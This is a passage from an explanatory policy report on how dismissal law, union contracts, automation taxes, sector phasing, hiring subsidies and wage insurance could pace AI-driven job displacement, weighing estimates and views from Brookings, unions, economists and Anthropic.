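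German works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace, have more influence. If a firm with 100 staff plans to dismiss 30 of them because of AI, it has to take these steps:

1. It informs the works council and negotiates over whether, when and how to make the change.
2. If they can't agree, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. The board can't stop the employer from going ahead.
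3. They negotiate a social plan to compensate the workers. If they fail, the board can impose one.
4. The firm notifies the employment agency, consults the works council on each dismissal and gives notice.

The process delays a dismissal and makes it more expensive, but doesn't forbid it. Social plan talks commonly start at half a month's pay per year of service. For 30 people earning $60,000 a year with 12 years' service each, that comes to $900,000. The negotiations can take months, and the notice periods add to the delay.

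A works council may have more power when the firm first introduces AI. German employers need the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and many AI tools record what their users do. The council can use this to negotiate guarantees on jobs or training before the system starts. The requirement applies even if the firm never dismisses anyone, so it could slow adoption in a way that dismissal law can't. The EU's AI Act doesn't prohibit layoffs, but TechTarget notes that it limits how employers use AI to make decisions about staff and requires them to involve workers' representatives.

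### The dockworkers' contract

A union can sometimes negotiate a ban on full automation. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, went on strike for three days in October 2024, with automation one of the main issues. Its current contract, which runs until September 2030, bans fully automated terminals and equipment and requires employers to agree staffing with the union before they introduce partly automated machinery.

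The dockworkers' contract controls the use of the technology itself, so employers can't avoid it by waiting for workers to retire. It also protects jobs for future dockworkers, whereas dismissal law protects only current employees. It lasts about six years, far longer than any notice period.

Few other workers could get the same terms. Dockworkers can stop most of a coast's container trade, and shippers can't quickly send all of it elsewhere. If an accounting firm's staff go on strike, its clients can hire another firm the same week, perhaps one that uses AI. Union membership is also very low in much of the office work that AI affects. Even dockworkers could lose work under the ban if cargo moved to the Pacific coast, where another union's contract allows automated terminals.

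### Britain tightens and Germany plans to loosen

The United Kingdom is extending job protection to newer employees by cutting the qualifying period for unfair-dismissal claims to six months in January 2027. The Employment Rights Act 2025 also removes the cap on compensation, which limited most awards to a year's pay or less. The government had promised protection from the first day but dropped that promise to get the law through Parliament.

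After the change, a British employer will still be able to replace a recent recruit with AI, because redundancy remains a fair reason for dismissal. But once the recruit has six months' service, the employer will have to show that the redundancy was genuine and the procedure fair, and mistakes could cost it more. Statutory redundancy pay still starts only after two years, so the main added burden of dismissing someone before then is legal risk. Employers can reduce that risk by following a fair procedure, which suggests a modest effect on both dismissals and hiring.

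The United Kingdom is moving to the six-month qualifying period that Germany already has for workplaces with more than ten employees. The German government plans to loosen its rules on dismissal and fixed-term contracts, which would go against the recent trend across the OECD.

The effect on AI displacement would depend on which rules Germany loosens most. Employers there can already hire someone on a fixed-term contract for up to two years without giving a reason. If the government extends that freedom but leaves permanent contracts largely unchanged, it will repeat the two-tier reforms of southern Europe. Firms would then be more likely to hire temporary staff for jobs they expect to automate, because those contracts can end without notice, a social plan or a reason. Making permanent staff easier to dismiss would do less to push new recruits into temporary jobs, but it would shorten the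 delay before long-serving employees lose their jobs.

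## How much time regulation could gain, and other ways to pace deployment

A few extra months in a job help an individual displaced worker, but giving everyone the same few months does little to shorten the retraining queue. A rough calculation shows how much regulation would have to slow displacement to keep the queue short.

### Displacement and retirement

If careers last 40 years and all age groups are the same size, one worker in 40 retires each year, or 2.5% of the workforce. Employers can remove those posts without putting anyone out of work, provided the young people who would have filled them train for something else. The next table compares this rate with Levy Yeyati's two paths, in which 35% of work eventually shifts to AI.

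| Share of the workforce | Slow path | Fast path |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced in the peak year | 2.6% | 8.8% |
| Retiring each year | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Displaced as adoption goes from 10% to 90% | 28% in 14.6 years | 28% in 4.4 years |
| Retiring over the same period | 37% | 11% |

On the slow path, displacement exceeds retirements for about three years, and by very little. On the fast path, AI displaces 17% of the workforce beyond what retirements can cover. To keep the peak of this excess down to 2.5%, regulation would have to stretch the transition from 4.4 years to about 15.

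Resignations let a single firm shrink without layoffs, but across the economy only people who stop working altogether reduce the number who need a job. If ten people leave an insurer for a bank, the insurer can abolish ten posts, but the bank has ten fewer vacancies for everyone else. So while a firm might lose 10% of its staff a year through attrition, the economy as a whole can lose only about a quarter of that share.

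Even 2.5% is optimistic, because people retire from every kind of job. If AI took over whole occupations that make up 35% of employment, only about 0.9% of the workforce would retire from those occupations each year. The other 1.6% would retire from jobs such as nursing or plumbing, which displaced office workers could take only after retraining. The calculation also assumes there is other work for new entrants to train for.

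But AI may displace far fewer people than the model assumes. If it displaced 6% to 7% of workers, as Goldman Sachs has estimated, retirements would be enough to absorb the job losses even on the fast path. Many displaced workers might also manage without much help. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million most exposed US workers are in jobs whose workers have, on average, a high capacity to cope with a job change.

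The current speed of adoption seems to lie between the two paths. Eurostat found that AI use among EU firms rose from 13.5% in 2024 to 20% in 2025. If that rise is the start of an S-shaped curve that ends with every firm using AI, κ is about 0.47. Adoption would then take a little over nine years to rise from 10% to 90%, and displacement would peak at 4.1% of the workforce a year. This is a guess from two data points, and a firm can use AI without automating much work.

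Displacement may also come in bursts. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. If so, job losses in the worst year would be much higher than a smooth curve implies, and they would come when few employers were hiring.

### How long each rule delays a job loss

Retraining takes about nine and a half months if there is no wait for a place. The table below compares this with the delays worked out in earlier sections.

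| Rule | Plausible delay | As a multiple of retraining time |
|---|---|---|
| Average OECD notice after four years' service | 1.3 months | 0.1 |
| The same notice plus the procedure for a mass dismissal | 2.3 months | 0.2 |
| Dismissal cost of 2.4 months' pay | 0.6 to 4.2 months | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Dismissal cost of a year's pay | 3.4 months to 1.9 years | 0.4 to 2.4 |
| Short-time work | 1 to 2 years | 1.3 to 2.5 |
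| Ban on dismissals | 4 to 14 years to shed 35% of posts | 5 or more |

For dismissal costs, the shorter delay applies if AI costs halve every year and the longer one if they fall by 10% a year. For the ban, the figure is four years if 10% of staff leave each year and 14 years if nobody leaves except to retire.

Notice periods and ordinary severance give workers less time than they need to retrain. Short-time work lasts long enough, but ordinary schemes exclude jobs that have permanently disappeared, and few workers on them train. Only a ban on layoffs gives existing staff plenty of time, but it would make it harder for new entrants to find work, because firms would shrink by not hiring for years.

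Like short-time work, most of these rules would delay the peak of displacement without lowering it much, so they would help mainly if governments used the extra time to add training places.

### How fast AI is improving

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026.

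If that continued, the time horizon would grow about sixfold, to roughly 170 hours, or a month of full-time work, while a displaced worker retrained. Some people would then finish training for jobs that AI had already learned to do. Legislation is also slow compared with AI progress. California's employment department doesn't have to report on AI and hiring until January 2028, when the time horizon would be about 12 times as long as it is now.

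The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but plausible errors could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

It is much less clear that progress on tests carries over to ordinary jobs. METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and AI did worse on those. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the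 estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR's trend is therefore a poor predictor of displacement, which depends on how quickly firms reorganise. But it is a reason to doubt any plan that assumes AI's abilities will stay roughly the same during the two or three years a new law takes to have an effect.

### A temporary tax on automation

Deployment pacing means deliberately limiting how fast firms adopt AI, rather than how fast AI companies develop it. The simplest version is a temporary tax on using AI in place of people. Firms can avoid a dismissal cost by waiting for staff to leave, but they would still owe this tax if they replaced those staff with AI.

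The evidence for such a tax comes from economic models, including Lehr and Restrepo's estimate that a 7.5–10% tax on automating routine jobs would have been worthwhile. AI costs may be falling too fast for a tax of that size to have much effect. Suppose a firm is choosing between AI and a new recruit costing $60,000 a year. With a 10% tax, it picks AI once the pre-tax price falls below about $54,500, instead of $60,000. The tax delays that choice by less than two months if AI costs halve every year, and by 11 months if they fall by 10% a year. If costs halve every year, a delay of nine and a half months would require a tax of about 73%.

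The tax would gain even less time if it applied only to model use. In the earlier example, the AI system cost $20,000 in model use and $40,000 in checking, software and staff time, so a 10% tax on model use would raise the total cost by only about 3%.

It is also hard to tax AI use that replaces workers without taxing use that helps them. An accountant may use the same software to serve more clients or to do without an assistant, and a tax on usage would discourage both. New York lawmakers have introduced bills that would tax companies that replace workers or deny them subsidies, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Those bills rightly target replacement, but officials would have to establish why a job disappeared, a problem that already weakens AI disclosure laws.

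Firms would pay the tax first and pass some of it on to customers. Workers could lose too if the tax kept them from tools that made them more productive. In return, the government would have money for retraining, which was part of Bill Gates's case for a robot tax almost a decade ago.

### Introducing AI one sector at a time

A government could instead let AI take over work in some sectors before others. Unlike a uniform delay, this would lower the peak rate of displacement. If the government divided the economy into three equal groups of sectors and let each start on the fast path four years after the previous one, displacement would peak at about 3.1% of the workforce a year instead of 8.8%. The last group would reach 90% of eventual adoption after about 12 years.

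Existing US rules fall far short of such a plan. Brookings describes 2025 Illinois laws that forbid using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in other states would protect media workers, schoolteachers and truck drivers. Several states also require human judgement in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. Legislators wrote many of these rules mainly to protect the public, and the rules cover few of the office jobs most exposed to AI. Brookings does not estimate how many jobs they have preserved.

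The closest evidence on phasing comes from trade. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, Colombia would have done better to open its economy more slowly than it did. But less educated Danish textile workers lost a great deal of pay even though the EU removed its textile quotas in stages.

If deployment is phased by sector, a bookkeeper who loses her job early might retrain for work in a protected sector and be displaced again four years later. Protected professions would also lobby to make their protection permanent, and their customers would wait longer for cheaper services. Many sectors use the same AI tools for routine office work, so a hospital might have to keep its invoice clerks while a retailer automated the same job.

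### Subsidies for first jobs and apprenticeships

AI seems to have reduced employment mainly by slowing hiring, so the most direct response is to pay firms to hire new entrants. A hiring subsidy makes recruits cheaper relative to AI. An apprenticeship subsidy also funds training that firms might not otherwise provide, because another employer could later hire the people they train.

Italy's 2015 subsidy is good evidence that employers respond to subsidies, although some probably only hired sooner than planned. It also covered permanent hires of all ages, so it is an imperfect guide to first jobs. In an economic policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) cites research that found significant income gains from short training programmes tied to particular employers and sectors. Evidence on traditional government retraining is mixed.

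The main weakness of a hiring subsidy is that it also covers people firms would have hired anyway. If a firm would have hired 80 graduates without a subsidy and hires 100 with one of $10,000 per graduate, each extra job costs the public $50,000. The subsidy must also grow as AI gets cheaper. If AI costs $45,000 a year and a recruit costs $60,000, a subsidy of $15,000 a year closes the gap. If the cost of AI halves, the subsidy must rise to $37,500.

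Subsidies therefore make more sense for jobs in which beginners learn something AI can't yet do than for jobs that are disappearing. Brookings points to skilled nursing and the building trades, which are short of workers, and notes that both US parties support apprenticeships. Taxpayers bear the cost, but subsidies, unlike a ban on dismissals, help people who don't yet have a job.

### Wage insurance

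Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Suppose a worker's pay falls from $60,000 to $45,000 a year. A scheme that covered half the gap for two years would pay her $15,000 in total. She would have more reason to accept the new job quickly, which would shorten the wait for other job seekers. The extra pay should also keep some people from leaving the labour force.

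The evidence on wage insurance differs by country. According to Anthropic's summary, US research suggests that it gets more people into work and pays for itself through lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher income tax revenue. Studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. AI Frontiers calls the evidence promising, which is fair for the United States but too optimistic for the three countries together.

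Wage insurance suits workers like those Braxton and Taska describe, who find work again but at lower pay. It doesn't slow displacement or create jobs, and people looking for a first job get nothing from it because they have no earlier wage to insure. Taxpayers bear the cost if the US savings don't appear elsewhere.

### When the work can move abroad

Taxes and limits on AI raise the cost of doing work in the country that adopts them. As with dismissal law, customers may then turn to foreign competitors that use AI, and the country would lose tax revenue as well as jobs. A tax on AI might also lead firms to send work to cheaper human staff abroad.

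A government could tax AI-produced services based on where the customer is, as with value-added tax. But its tax office would need to know whether a foreign company had used AI to do the work. Limits on AI use are easier to enforce when someone has to provide the service in person or hold a local licence, as with a teacher or a therapist. Wage insurance and subsidies for first jobs avoid this problem because they don't make domestic production more expensive.

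### Who wants to slow deployment

Brookings sorts the policies into four types. Brakes slow the automation of work, steers influence the choices of employers and workers, buffers reduce the harm from lost income, and shifts change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter working week. Brookings argues for all four and says that brakes needn't discourage firms from using AI in ways that keep people in work. That is true of a rule requiring human judgement, but less so of a tax on AI use.

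Unions put more weight on bargaining. Christy Hoffman, who leads the global union federation UNI, calls for commitments on notice and consultation, and for taxes or shorter working weeks that encourage companies to keep their staff, in *Workers must have a seat at the AI bargaining table* (Hoffman, Kinder and Puentes, 2025).

More than 200 economists and researchers, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed the letter "We Must Act Now" in July 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* (2026). Anton Korinek, one of its organisers, said that earlier technologies gave societies decades to adapt but "AI may give us only a few years". The letter calls for incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing workers, but proposes no specific laws. It is therefore evidence that many economists want to prepare for AI's effects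 on work, but not that they support slowing AI deployment.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI deployment may need to slow down because of the risk to jobs, according to 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 7 December. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026) gives a weaker version, in which employment risks could affect when AI systems are introduced, which may be a forecast rather than a recommendation. In both reports he opposes a pause by the US industry alone. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would support a pause in AI development, as distinct from deployment, only if it were verifiable and included China.

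Amodei was more specific in a June essay, which proposed incentives to slow or reduce displacement and better data on it, according to Fortune (2026). He also suggested a basic income if demand for labour fell permanently. In a framework published the same month, Anthropic said that if unemployment reached about 10%, it would back government rules and incentives for firms "that manage the pace of displacement". The rules would have to apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise argues that voluntary action is no substitute for a common standard. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors, and in a trigger well above today's unemployment rate of 4%.

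That trigger might come too late. On Levy Yeyati's fast path, the queue would take about a year and a half to add six percentage points to unemployment, assuming nobody left the labour force. Displacement would peak only about eight months after that. If some people stopped looking for work, unemployment would rise more slowly and the trigger would come even later. Rules would have to be ready in advance to have much effect on the peak.

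Critics think even this is premature. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* argues that AI-related job losses don't show up in employment records, and that governments should enforce and update existing law before adding new mandates. It accepts that young workers in some professions face real pressure, but argues that no one can yet tell whether this will last. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also argues for targeted policies over sweeping intervention.

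The critics are right that total job losses have been small so far, and a tax or ban introduced now could do more harm than the displacement it prevented. But the industry data they cite end in August 2025, and US payroll records show the gap for young workers still widening in mid-2026. Their objection is also weaker against a rule passed now that takes effect only if displacement speeds up, because such a rule would do little harm if the critics turned out to be right. A trigger based on hiring in exposed occupations would probably respond sooner than one based on unemployment, but high interest rates or remote work could also set it off.
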